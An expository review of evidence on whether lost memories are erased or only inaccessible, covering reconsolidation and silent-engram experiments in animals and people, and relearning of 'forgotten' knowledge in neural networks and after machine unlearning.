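Tay, Bolt and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in a series of experiments with 399 students, reported in *Reminder-dependent alterations in long-term declarative memory expression*. In the first, 30 people learned the names of 20 pictured objects. Two days later, some returned to the same room and experimenter, answered a question about the first session, and learned a second list. Others learned the second list in a different building with a different experimenter, and a third group did not learn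 it.

When later recalling the first list, the reminded group included far more objects from the second list than the other groups did (p < 0.001). All three groups recalled a similar number of the original objects, so the new objects had not displaced the old ones. The experiment cannot show that the reminder made the first memory unstable, because the reminded students had learned both lists in the same place with the same person. That would make the lists easier to confuse even if both memories were intact.

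In later experiments, Tay's team replaced the second list with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. The game was meant to compete with a reactivated picture for visual memory. Students learned a set of pictures online, and a day or two later some of them received a reminder. Each student then either played Tetris or watched a video of ink drops. Playing the game after a reminder reduced later recall of the pictures. It did not affect memory for Swahili words in a similar experiment with 86 people.

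This pattern makes sense if the game interferes specifically with visual memories, but the two experiments also differed in how the students learned and how the researchers tested them. The Tetris result is better evidence of a weakened memory than mistaken additions are, because the students recalled fewer of the original pictures. But it is less like an edit that replaces content, because the game taught them nothing about the pictures.

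In people, the most repeatable behavioural changes after a reminder seem to involve declarative memory, most clearly memory for lists of objects. Tay and colleagues note that research groups have largely repeated their own findings, but that agreement between groups is weaker. The evidence is less favourable for fear and weaker still for finger sequences. In animals, the best results come from reward memories. In Kredlow's meta-analysis, retrieval-extinction had a large and significant effect on the return of these memories but no significant advantage for fear. None of these results yet shows that new learning replaces the old memory, as a lasting edit would require. People who add new objects to an old list can still recall the old objects, and an animal that stops seeking a reward may still remember it.

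## Judging whether a missing memory has been erased

When an animal stops responding to a cue, its memory may be gone or only inaccessible, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore look for signs of a surviving memory by waiting, giving reminders, retraining the animal, or stimulating the cells thought to store the memory. These methods can show that a memory still exists but can't prove that it is gone.

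### Five standards for erasure

These standards run from the easiest to meet to the hardest.

| Standard | Result that rules out complete erasure | How researchers could miss a surviving memory |
|---|---|---|
| No response to the cue | The animal responds | Another memory, such as extinction, holds the response back |
| No return with time or after a reminder | The response comes back | The delay was too short or the reminder unsuitable |
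| No savings | The animal relearns faster than one never taught | Interference from other learning slows it down |
| No response when experimenters stimulate the storing cells | The animal responds | They stimulated too few cells, or the wrong ones |
| No physical trace | Some of the change that stored the memory remains | The change is in a place or form that nobody measured |

A failure to find the memory still counts as evidence, depending on how sensitive the search was. Let p be the probability before a test that the memory survives, and d the chance that the test would reveal a surviving memory. If an erased memory never produces a response, the probability that the memory survives after a negative result is

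p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the probability that the memory survives is about 0.17. If a second, independent test with the same sensitivity also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero only if a test can never miss a surviving memory. Two reminders that fail for the same reason are not independent, so the second adds little evidence.

Many claims of erasure rest on whether fear returns. In their review *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement as the indicators of whether a memory is gone. By this standard, they count a fear as erased when rats have extinction training within an hour of learning it and the fear does not come back. They also count Schiller's 2010 experiment in people as erasure, although the much larger replication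 had failed more than four years before the review. They acknowledge that nobody has a plausible explanation of the essential difference between erasure and extinction.

A savings test is more demanding, but in animals it needs a careful baseline. A rat that has already experienced the chamber and the shock may learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the link between them. The comparison animals should therefore have the same exposure to both, but unpaired. Even with this control, slow relearning can occur without erasure. Monfils's rats would have shown no savings after retrieval-extinction, although their earlier training was still affecting them.

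To stimulate the cells that store a memory, researchers first have to identify them. In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) count neurons that were active during learning as an engram only if silencing them impairs the memory and activating them brings it to mind.

The strictest standard cannot be met with present methods, because nobody has a full list of the changes that store even one memory. Brain scans of people are far from providing one. A reviewer of *Neural Traces of Forgotten Memories Persist in Humans and are Behaviorally Relevant* called its evidence preliminary, partly because some important results did not appear consistently with both scanning methods.

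### Lost, inaccessible or tied to the drug

Karim Nader and Oliver Hardt have defended the view that when a treatment given around the time of a reminder causes amnesia, the stored memory is lost. They argue that the treatment prevents the synapses from restabilizing, which removes the information they held. A memory that comes back does not refute this view, because the loss can be partial and the remnant might grow stronger with time or with another reminder. They also object that the rival view, that the memory is still stored but can't be retrieved, is hard to refute. If a memory never returns, supporters of that view can always say that nobody has found the right cue.

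The rival view is that the memory survives but the animal cannot retrieve it. Donald Lewis and Ralph Miller, two of the three researchers who published the 1968 experiment with electroconvulsive shock, came to favour this explanation. Their main evidence is that animals with experimental amnesia often recover the memory after a reminder that seems to teach them nothing new, which would be impossible if the information were no longer in the brain.

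Pascale Gisquet-Verrier and David Riccio propose a more specific kind of retrieval failure. A drug changes an animal's internal state, and if the animal has just recalled a memory, that state may become part of it. By the test the next day, the drug has worn off, so one of the cues for the memory is missing. If so, giving the drug again before the test should bring the memory back, whereas a second dose could hardly restore a memory that the first had destroyed.

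### Fear that returned after anisomycin

Lattal and Abel reported in 2004 that amnesia after a reminder could be temporary. They taught mice to fear a chamber and injected anisomycin either right after training or after a later reminder, when the mice were returned to the chamber. The day after the injection, both groups froze less than untreated mice. Three weeks later, the mice injected after training still showed amnesia, but those injected after the reminder froze as much as the untreated mice. The fear returned whether the reminder had been short or long. It returned only in the chamber where the mice had been shocked, so they had not become more fearful in general.

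Complete loss of storage cannot explain this recovery. Partial loss could, if the remaining memory strengthened over the three weeks, but it would have to strengthen just enough to produce the normal level of fear. The drug-state account is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the results, because the mice were free of the drug on both tests but remembered on only one. A defender could reply that animals become less sensitive to a change of context over time, and that the same may be true of a change of internal state.

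Trent, Barnes and colleagues (2015), in *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, used a reminder shock to recover rats' fear of a chamber. They gave the rats one shock of 0.5 milliamps in the chamber, returned them to it a few days later for two minutes, and then infused anisomycin into the dorsal hippocampus, a region important for memories of places. The rats froze less at a later test, as expected. A further shock of 0.25 milliamps, too weak to make an untrained rat afraid of the chamber, restored the fear.

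The team got the same result when it blocked the production of Zif268 or Arc, two proteins that neurons make after recall and that many researchers consider necessary for reconsolidation. The Zif268 result is especially informative because, in the laboratory's earlier work, the amnesia from blocking Zif268 had not faded with time, and restoring the drug state had not reversed it. The memory had seemed permanently lost on those tests, but it came back after one weak shock.

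The shock might have taught the rats something new instead of reviving the old memory. To check this, Trent and colleagues infused anisomycin again after the weak shock, which should have stopped the rats from forming a lasting new memory, but the fear still returned. This control is good but incomplete, because the drug reached only the hippocampus and a remnant in the amygdala could have grown stronger. The experiment was in effect a savings test. The treated rats learned fear from a shock too weak to teach it to an untrained rat, which shows that some of the memory survived but not how much.

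Trent's team proposes that the proteins made after a brief reminder hold back extinction. Blocking them would let the rat extinguish its fear after only two minutes in the chamber, and the fear could then return as it does after ordinary extinction. This explains Lattal and Abel's result well, because extinguished fear tends to recover with time, but it fits less well with the laboratory's own earlier result, in which blocking Zif268 caused amnesia and the fear did not recover.

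The researchers go too far in arguing that a single example of rescue favours extinction over reconsolidation, because rescue is also possible after partial storage loss or retrieval failure. They accept that other memories, particularly emotional ones that depend on the amygdala, may still undergo reconsolidation.

### Recalling a lost memory with light

Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and their colleagues tested retrieval failure more directly in 2015, by stimulating the cells that had been active when mice learned a fear. The mice carried genes that made active neurons produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets blue light switch a neuron on (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018, *United states of amnesia*). Doxycycline, a drug in their food, blocked production of the protein. The researchers removed the drug about a day before training, so that neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus,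 became labelled with the protein as the mice learned.

The researchers shocked the mice in one chamber, then immediately injected them with anisomycin or salt water. The next day, the anisomycin group froze much less in that chamber than the salt-water group. The day after that, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and shone light on the labelled cells through an optic fibre, alternating three minutes off and three minutes on. Both groups froze only when the light was on, and by similar amounts. A day later, the anisomycin mice still showed amnesia in the original chamber.

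Mice whose cells had been labelled in the chamber without a shock did not freeze under the light, so the fear depended on what the mice had learned. In another control, the researchers silenced part of the hippocampus during training so that the mice could not form the memory properly. Light on the labelled cells later produced no fear in these mice either.

Light also brought back fear when the researchers used cycloheximide instead of anisomycin, when they tested the mice eight days after training, and when they labelled cells in the lateral amygdala while the mice learned to fear a tone. Mice with amnesia also avoided the part of an enclosure where the light came on, so the response was not limited to freezing.

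One experiment applied the method to amnesia after a reminder. Eleven mice received anisomycin and eleven received salt water after returning to the chamber where they had been shocked. The anisomycin mice froze less in the chamber the next day. A day later, light on the labelled cells still made both groups freeze, so the drug had not erased the memory by the fourth standard in the table.

These results also weaken the case for erasure in Lattal and Abel's other finding, that fear did not return within three weeks in mice given anisomycin straight after training. Amnesia can evidently last a long time without the memory being gone, since Ryan's team used light to recall a memory after the same kind of treatment.

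Researchers call a trace like this a silent engram, because natural cues no longer retrieve it but artificial stimulation still can. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), also from Tonegawa's laboratory, likewise found that engram cells survive in mice with amnesia from protein-synthesis inhibitors, and that activating these cells with light can produce recall.

### Connections and their strength

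Ryan's team also examined the labelled cells for physical changes. In mice given salt water after training, these cells had stronger incoming synapses than neighbouring cells. They also had more dendritic spines, the small projections where many synapses form. Neither difference appeared in mice given anisomycin. If the stronger synapses and extra spines stored the memory, activating the cells with light should not have brought it back in these mice.

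Anisomycin left one difference between labelled and unlabelled cells intact. Labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to labelled cells in CA3, the next region of the hippocampus, than to unlabelled cells there. Shining light on the dentate gyrus also reactivated labelled cells in CA3 and the amygdala about as well in amnesic mice as in the others.

*What is memory?* concludes that the pattern of connections stores a memory, while the strength of the synapses determines how easily an animal can retrieve it. To see how this could work, suppose a cell fires when its total input reaches 8, and a familiar place activates ten of the cells connected to it. If each strengthened synapse contributes 1, the total is 10 and the cell fires. If anisomycin leaves each synapse at 0.5, the total is 5 and the cell does not fire.

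Light can activate many more of the labelled cells at once than a natural cue does. If it activates twenty that connect to the same cell, their weak synapses together supply 10 and the cell fires. A neighbouring cell with connections from only eight of them receives 4 and does not fire. All the synapses are equally weak in this example, so the pattern of connections alone determines which cells respond.

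The proposal fits the light experiments, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The researchers measured connections when they gave anisomycin after training, but not when they gave it after a reminder. For amnesia after a reminder, they showed only that light could still produce fear. Surviving connections might also be only part of what a memory needs. For example, if synaptic strength records how dangerous a place is, a mouse that loses differences in strength has lost information even if it can still freeze.

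Storage and access may also be less separate than the proposal implies. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award feature* describes work published in 2026 by Sungmo Park, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues, who attribute silent engrams being inaccessible in mice to disrupted connections. If they are right, connections matter for retrieval as well as storage.

Ryan and Paul Frankland have extended the idea to ordinary forgetting, suggesting that weaker synapses make engram cells harder to reach and that the change is reversible. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, notes that their proposal assumes the consolidation hypothesis, in which learning strengthens the connections between active cells. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio's account does not require that assumption. They agree with Ryan that a memory can survive amnesia, but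 attribute the amnesia to a missing cue.

### Recovering a memory or creating a response

A sceptic could say that the light creates fear instead of making the animal recall it. The flashes make a set of neurons fire together in a way that no natural experience does. If those neurons connect to the amygdala, directly or indirectly, strong enough stimulation might cause freezing whether or not the animal remembers anything.

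The best evidence against this objection comes from the mice that had not received a shock. Their labelled cells also responded to light, but they did not freeze, so something that distinguished a dangerous place from a harmless one must have survived anisomycin. But it may have been a remnant of the memory. When Ryan's team returned amnesic mice to the original chamber, the labelled cells in CA3 and the amygdala still became active more often than chance would predict, though less often than in untreated mice. The team attributed this to incomplete amnesia. Light may have amplified a weakened memory enough for the mice to freeze normally.

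The labelling also gives the experimenter information that the mouse may have lost. The labels record which cells were active during training, before the drug can interfere. An amnesic brain might keep the connections between those cells but lose the means to select them. The mouse would still have lost something, even if an experimenter could use the labels to select the cells for it.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (Power, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to infant memories, which mice, like people, normally lose. Mice trained at 17 days old had forgotten their fear of a chamber eight days later. At 63 days old, shining light on the cells labelled in infancy made these mice freeze, but it did not have this effect on mice that had not been shocked as infants. No drug caused the forgetting, so silent engrams are not just a side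 effect of anisomycin.

The team then tried to restore natural recall. They gave the now adult mice shocks in one chamber while using light to reactivate the cells that had been active when the mice explored a different chamber as infants. The mice later froze in the chamber they had explored as infants, but not in a third one. Power and colleagues describe this as permanently reinstating a lost memory. The result is good evidence that the memory of the place had survived, but the shocks were new, so the procedure deliberately created at least part of the fear.

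Using light to make a mouse recognize another mouse is harder than using it to make a mouse freeze. Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, introduced mice to a stranger alongside a familiar cagemate. Mice spend more time exploring a stranger than a cagemate, but a day later they explored both equally, which showed that they recognized the newcomer. Mice kept awake for six hours after the first meeting still treated the newcomer as a stranger.

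A few minutes before the test, shining light on the cells labelled during that meeting restored recognition. The same light had no effect in mice without the light-sensitive channel, so neither the light alone nor its heat was responsible. Roflumilast, a drug that slows the breakdown of a signalling molecule involved in memory, also restored recognition when injected into the body half an hour before the test, even five days after the meeting. The drug contains no information about which animal a mouse met, so that information must still have been in the brain.

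A treatment that made mice less curious about strangers would also produce equal exploration. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan stress that researchers should test such treatments on healthy animals too, because changes in arousal or attention can look like better memory. Sarma and colleagues report that light could selectively bring back the memories of individual encounters, which a general loss of curiosity would not explain. In their experiments, light delivered three days after the meeting also restored recognition when the mice were tested two days later, without further stimulation. Ryan's amnesic mice, by contrast, again failed to recognize the dangerous chamber once the light was off.

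### Switching a memory off and on

The experiments with anisomycin suggest that animals can keep a memory without strengthened synapses. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) show how much those synapses still matter by changing their strength directly. Rapid stimulation tends to cause long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, while slow stimulation tends to cause long-term depression (LTD), a lasting decrease.

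The researchers replaced the tone with light that stimulated nerve fibres carrying information about sound to the lateral amygdala, and they paired this light with a foot shock. The rats had already learned to press a lever for a reward, and the team measured fear as a drop in pressing. After the pairing, the light alone made the rats stop pressing. In brain slices from trained animals, the synapses also showed signs of LTP.

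The team then gave 12 trained rats 900 flashes at one per second, a pattern that causes LTD. The next day the rats no longer reacted to the light with fear. Five bursts of 100 flashes, at 100 per second, brought the fear back a day later. The researchers removed and restored the fear a second time in the same rats. In separate recordings from anaesthetized rats, slow flashes reduced the amygdala's response to about 82% of its original size, and rapid flashes raised it to about 118%.

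Rapid flashes had no such effect on rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. These rats are a strong control because they had never learned to fear the light. If LTD had returned the trained rats to that state, rapid flashes should have left them unafraid too. Something else from the training must have survived, perhaps changes at other synapses, and the weakened synapses kept the rats from expressing it.

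Nabavi's results fit the idea that synaptic strength controls access to a memory, but also show that the memory needs a certain amount of strength to work at all. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* describes the experiment as perhaps the closest any single paper has come to meeting Charles Stevens's four requirements for showing that LTP underlies memory. One requirement is that causing LTP should cause learning. Nabavi's team did not quite meet it, because LTP restored a memory but could not create one in an untrained rat.

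Timing also affects what LTD does. According to *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, similar treatment impaired memory in mice when given 30 minutes or 24 hours after training, but not when given about five minutes after. Mice that had the early treatment also kept their memory when the researchers weakened the same synapses again a day later. The early treatment apparently caused the brain to store the memory at other synapses. Weakening one set of synapses can therefore fail to remove a memory.

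Rapid flashes did not restore fear after extinction, whether the rats had learned to fear a tone or the light. This supports Bouton's view of extinction as a second memory. It also suggests a way to test Trent's explanation of amnesia after a reminder. Strengthening the original synapses should restore the fear if the drug works by weakening them, but not if it works by speeding up extinction.

### Memories that outlast forgetting and synapse loss

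Animals can also keep hidden traces of memories that they forget naturally. Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026), in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, trained fruit flies to avoid an odour by pairing it with electric shocks. The flies stopped avoiding it within about 24 hours, but began again after reminders that combined the odour with features of the original chamber, such as its lighting and texture. The odour alone did not restore the avoidance, and the reminders did not produce it in flies that had never experienced the odour paired with shocks.

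The researchers recorded activity in the flies' brains as the flies forgot. The memory trace in neurons that guide avoidance faded, but a separate trace persisted in neurons that do not normally affect behaviour. Reminders restored the first trace. Yang and colleagues call the one that persisted a silent memory trace, although the term is slightly broader here than in the mouse experiments, because a natural reminder can revive the memory. A researcher who had examined only the neurons that guide avoidance might have concluded that the memory was gone.

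The same experiments show that a reminder can produce a response without recovering a memory. During training, the flies had also smelled a second odour that never came with a shock. When the team used this harmless odour in the reminder, the flies began to avoid it as well. To show that a reminder has recovered a particular memory, researchers should therefore check that it does not produce a similar response to the wrong cue. Trent's rats passed a version of this test, because they could still tell the dangerous chamber from a new one.

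In another 2026 experiment, mice kept their memories after losing a large share of their synapses. Researchers in Okinawa and Tsukuba stimulated neurons that put mice into a state like hibernation. Mackenzie (2026) reports in *How memories may survive hibernation* that the mice rapidly lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centres, while key hubs survived. 张 (2026) reports in *记忆“住”在组团的神经突触结构里* that hippocampal neurons fired about 70% less, yet after waking the mice did as well on memory tests as before, and in some respects better.

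The team labelled synapses involved in a particular memory and examined them with an electron microscope. Those that survived hibernation lay in clusters. The researchers suggest that clusters support the memory and that the mice could lose isolated synapses without harm. This fits the idea that the pattern of connections is important, although other brain regions may also have helped to preserve the memories. Either way, the total number of synapses lost is a poor guide to whether a memory has gone, unless researchers know which synapses store it.

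## Why forgotten knowledge returns in neural networks

A little retraining can restore knowledge that an animal or a network seemed to have lost, and a network can even recover items that the retraining leaves out. Researchers can read and change every weight in a network, so they can explain this recovery in much more detail than they can explain recovery in a brain.

### Retraining on part of the old material

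In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, on 100 random associations between strings of ten binary digits. They then trained it on five new associations, which interfered with the old ones, and finally retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the network improved almost as much on the associations they left out as on the ones they included, even when they included only 10 of the 100.

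The associations were random, so practising one should teach the network little about the others. Hinton and Plaut attribute the improvement to the weights the associations share. Learning the five new items moved these weights away from their old values, and retraining on any of the old items moves them back.

They also calculated the size of the effect in a simpler network with no hidden units, after adding random noise to its weights. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, practising one item helps another about a quarter as much as practising the second item directly. If the network practises 50 of 100 items, an unpractised item gets help from all 50. A practised item gets its own full benefit plus help from the other 49. The unpractised items therefore improve

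50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

times as fast as the practised ones. This applies only at the start, because the help between items shrinks as retraining continues.

Harvey and Stone (1995) found in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that forgotten knowledge can return even when the retraining includes none of the old material. They taught a network of the same design 100 associations, disturbed it by training it on five new ones, and then trained it on another five. After one pass through the last five, performance on the original 100 improved in 241 of 380 runs (63%), but the share of runs that improved fell below half after the fifth pass. When they disturbed the weights with random noise instead, performance improved in 248 runs (65%), and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

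Their explanation is geometric. The weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Let r be the distance that the damage moved this point, and d the distance from its original position to a position that solves the new task. In a space with very many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. After the point has moved a fraction t of the way to the new solution, its squared distance from the original position is therefore about

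(1 − t)²r² + t²d².

With r = 1 and d = 2, this falls from 1 to 0.85 a tenth of the way along but rises to 1.25 by halfway. A little training on almost anything can bring the weights closer to their old values before further training moves them away again.

The experiment is weaker evidence than 380 independent runs would be, because every run began with the same trained network and reused the same 20 sets of new associations. Harvey and Stone also counted improvements without reporting how large they were. They mention Hinton's suggestion that the new training may just make the network's outputs less extreme, which could reduce the error without restoring any particular association.

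Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated recovery, which depends on having learned the items before, from generalization, which does not. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery even without generalization. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their original values, as Hinton and Plaut's explanation predicts.

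### A network with two weights

A linear network with two weights shows why this distinction matters for relearning tests. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned two items by setting both weights to 1. Item A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and item B has input (0.6, 0.8) and target 1.4. Retraining on A changes only the first weight, because A's second input is zero.

If damage changes the weights to (0, 0.5), the output for B is 0.4, an error of 1.0. Retraining on A alone restores the first weight to 1, which raises the output for B to 1.0 and cuts the error to 0.4. A network that had never learned either item might start from (0, 0), and training it on A would also reduce its error on B.

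| Network | Starting weights | Error on B before training on A | Error on B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Never taught | (0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Suppressed | (−0.67, 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The error drops by 0.6 in both the damaged and the never-taught network because the inputs for A and B overlap. This drop is generalization, so a researcher who compared only the improvements would find no sign of a trace. The trace shows in the final error, which is lower in the damaged network because that network still has half of its second weight.

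The last row is closer to what happens when unlearning only suppresses knowledge. The negative first weight cancels what remains in the second, so the network does as badly on B as one that never learned it. Training on A removes the cancellation, and the error on B falls to 0.4. Before retraining, no test of B could have distinguished this network from the one that was never taught it.

### Random damage and decay

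In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that after random damage to a linear network, relearning some items more often than not improves performance on the others. The probability is 0.68 on average with two weights and two items, and approaches 1 as the network and the number of items grow together. Relearning old items also helps more than learning new ones of the same kind.

In the two-weight network, retraining on A reduces the error on B, on average, because it repairs part of the damage that was also harming B. If damage adds a to the first weight and b to the second, the error on B is 0.6a + 0.8b. Retraining on A removes a and leaves 0.8b. When a and b are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², the average squared error on B falls from s² to 0.64s².

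The size of the recovery depends on how many items the network stores relative to its number of weights. With 100 weights, relearning 90 of 100 items removes about 90% of the average squared error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights, it removes only about 9%, because most of the damage to the weights lies in directions that relearning those items does not change.

*Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proves that decay has the opposite effect. If forgetting shrinks every weight towards zero by the same proportion, relearning some items makes the others worse on average. This result assumes that the targets are equally likely to be positive or negative, and it may not hold for a particular pair of items. For example, halving the weights (1, 1) gives an error of 0.7 on B, and retraining on A reduces that error to 0.4.

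If B's target had been −1.4, the network would have learned the weights (1, −2.5), and halving them would again give an error of 0.7. Retraining on A would then raise the output for B when it needs to fall, and the error would grow to 1.0. Averaged over the two targets, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.58. Retraining on A after random damage removes an error unrelated to B's target, but after decay it pushes B's output in a direction that is as likely to be wrong as right, and a push in the wrong direction adds more squared error than a push in the right direction removes.

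Decay therefore prevents one kind of recovery without erasing the knowledge. Anyone who knew that the weights had halved could double them and restore both items exactly. The result is also less useful for unlearning in real models, because the forgotten items usually resemble the retained ones and so have related targets.

People may show the same kind of recovery. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard, partly forgot them, and then relearned some of them. They also improved on the others, which they had not practised again. Not all studies of people have found this effect, and the effect does not show that brains forget through random changes in their synapses.

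### Recovery from retained images alone

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025, revised 2026), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found a much larger recovery in modern image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then made the network unlearn 500 aeroplane pictures, a tenth of that class, and trained it again on the retain set, which contained none of the 500.

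They chose unusual aeroplanes, which a model tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. A model can usually recognize a typical aeroplane in a picture it hasn't seen before, so its accuracy on typical pictures reveals little about what it has retained. For the never-taught baseline, they trained a model from scratch on the retain set alone.

Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, close to the baseline. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after ten more passes through the retained pictures. The baseline model stayed at about 50% after the same extra training, so the retained aeroplanes could not have taught the unlearned models to recognize the unusual ones. The result was similar when the forget set contained 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes.

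The methods that failed this test work in different ways. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model, Circuit Breakers does the same with the activations, and a third method trains the model on random labels. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which is meant to withstand further training, also gave no added protection.

A common privacy test would have missed the problem. In this test, called a membership-inference attack, someone tries to tell from a model's outputs which examples it was trained on. The version Siddiqui and colleagues used was right 51.6% of the time against SCRUB, barely better than guessing, although further training could restore almost all of the forgotten pictures. Their attack was simple, and a stronger one might have found traces of the pictures.

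When the researchers replaced the retained pictures in the retraining set with pictures the model had never seen, the forgotten ones recovered somewhat less, especially if the set included few or no pictures from the forget set. This fits Stone and Jupp's finding that training on old items restores other old items better than training on new ones does.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui's team suspected that the vulnerable methods had changed the weights too little, so they measured the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after unlearning. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that had moved them further generally resisted relearning better.

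Their second measure was linear mode connectivity. If W₀ is the full set of original weights and W₁ the set after unlearning, the weights

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

lie on a straight line between the two models as t goes from 0 to 1. The researchers tested the accuracy of the models along this line. If accuracy stays high throughout, the models are linearly connected. If it collapses partway, there is a barrier between them. They found a barrier between the original model and the one retrained from scratch, but none between the original and the model that SCRUB had produced.

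They turned these measures into three new unlearning methods. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set. Distance regularization trains on the retain set while rewarding the model for moving away from its original weights, with a loss of the form

J = L_retain − c‖W − W₀‖,

where ‖W − W₀‖ is the distance and c sets how much it counts. The third method creates a barrier by making the model halfway between the old and new weights perform badly. It produced a large barrier but a fairly short distance, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than the other two. Distance was therefore the better predictor.

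The researchers also tested the methods on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The first three columns of results show accuracy on the unusual pictures in the forget set, and the last shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures after the model has trained again on the retain set.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on the retain set | After adding 10 forgotten pictures | Test accuracy |
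|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 86.5% |
| Weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Distance regularization | 84.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |

Distance regularization came closest to the baseline after further training but was still about ten percentage points above it. Immediately after unlearning, it had barely outperformed SCRUB, so a test at that point would not have shown its advantage.

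On CIFAR-10, weight distortion reduced accuracy on the forget set to 43.5% after one pass over the retain set, and relearning raised it to 61.1%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training on the retain set, needed far more passes for a similar result. After ten passes, relearning brought accuracy back to 99.3%, and even after 100 passes, relearning raised it from 41.8% to 66.1%. Decay made the recovery smaller here but did not prevent it.

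In Stone and Jupp's networks, random damage allows recovery, but their theory predicts little recovery when a network has many more weights than items. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters for 50,000 pictures, so the success of weight distortion may not contradict their work. The comparison is loose, because ResNet-18 is not linear and its pictures are far from random.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of what a model has lost. In the two-weight network, the weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 from the original and the weights (0, 0.5) are 1.12 from it, yet retraining on A leaves both with an error of 0.4 on B, because the extra distance is in the weight that A repairs. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can also move the weights a long way without changing any output. A large distance makes recovery harder only if the change affects what stores the target knowledge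 and the later training does not reverse it.

The methods most resistant to relearning on CIFAR-10 were also the least accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Their results for ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large, are unclear because they write that distance regularization became vulnerable with unchanged settings but then list it among the robust methods.

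*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines decay and noise by repeatedly blending a model's weights with new random ones. After enough rounds, the weights resemble those of an untrained network. That would remove the target knowledge along with everything else the model had learned, so removing only the target is still difficult.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

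A model can also lose access to old knowledge when nobody is trying to remove it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a language model does worse on an old task after learning a new one but still has the knowledge needed for the old task. They found that the first steps of new training can disrupt the model's ability to apply that knowledge. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during the new training substantially reduced spurious forgetting.

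In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced a case where the forgetting reverses without any practice of the old facts. They trained a small language model on the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as home town or employer, the first group's answers came from one half of a list and the second group's from the other half. They then trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from the second group's half.

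The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly returned as the model learned them, even though the first group never reappeared in training. It then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves of the list, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

Palit's team explains the collapse with a simplified network. Questions about different people have similar wording, so the activations they produce have a part in common. Early in training, the new facts all push the model towards the second half of the list. This moves the activation h for every old fact in the same direction, at a rate of roughly

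dh/dt = −αδ,

where α is the share that the questions have in common and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The part of an error that is specific to one new fact affects that fact with a weight of only 1 divided by the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so the model learned what they had in common much faster than it learned each one.

Suppose the model gives Boston, the correct answer for a person it learned about earlier, a score of 5. Another town in the same half of the list scores 3, and a town in the other half scores 2. If the common shift adds 4 to every town in the other half, the town that scored 2 now scores 6 and becomes the model's answer. But Boston still scores higher than the other town in its half, so the stored information about this person is intact. Subtracting 4 from the shifted scores restores the correct answer.

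The recovery depends on normalization, a step in language models that rescales each activation to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that fixed size and leaves less for the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model begins to learn the new people individually, its predictions depend on that part, so further training reduces the shift. In the simplified network, recall never recovered without normalization. The later, slower decline instead occurs because changes specific to each old fact build up.

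The team tested this explanation in the language model by subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse followed by a recovery. These results are good evidence that the common shift causes most of the temporary loss.

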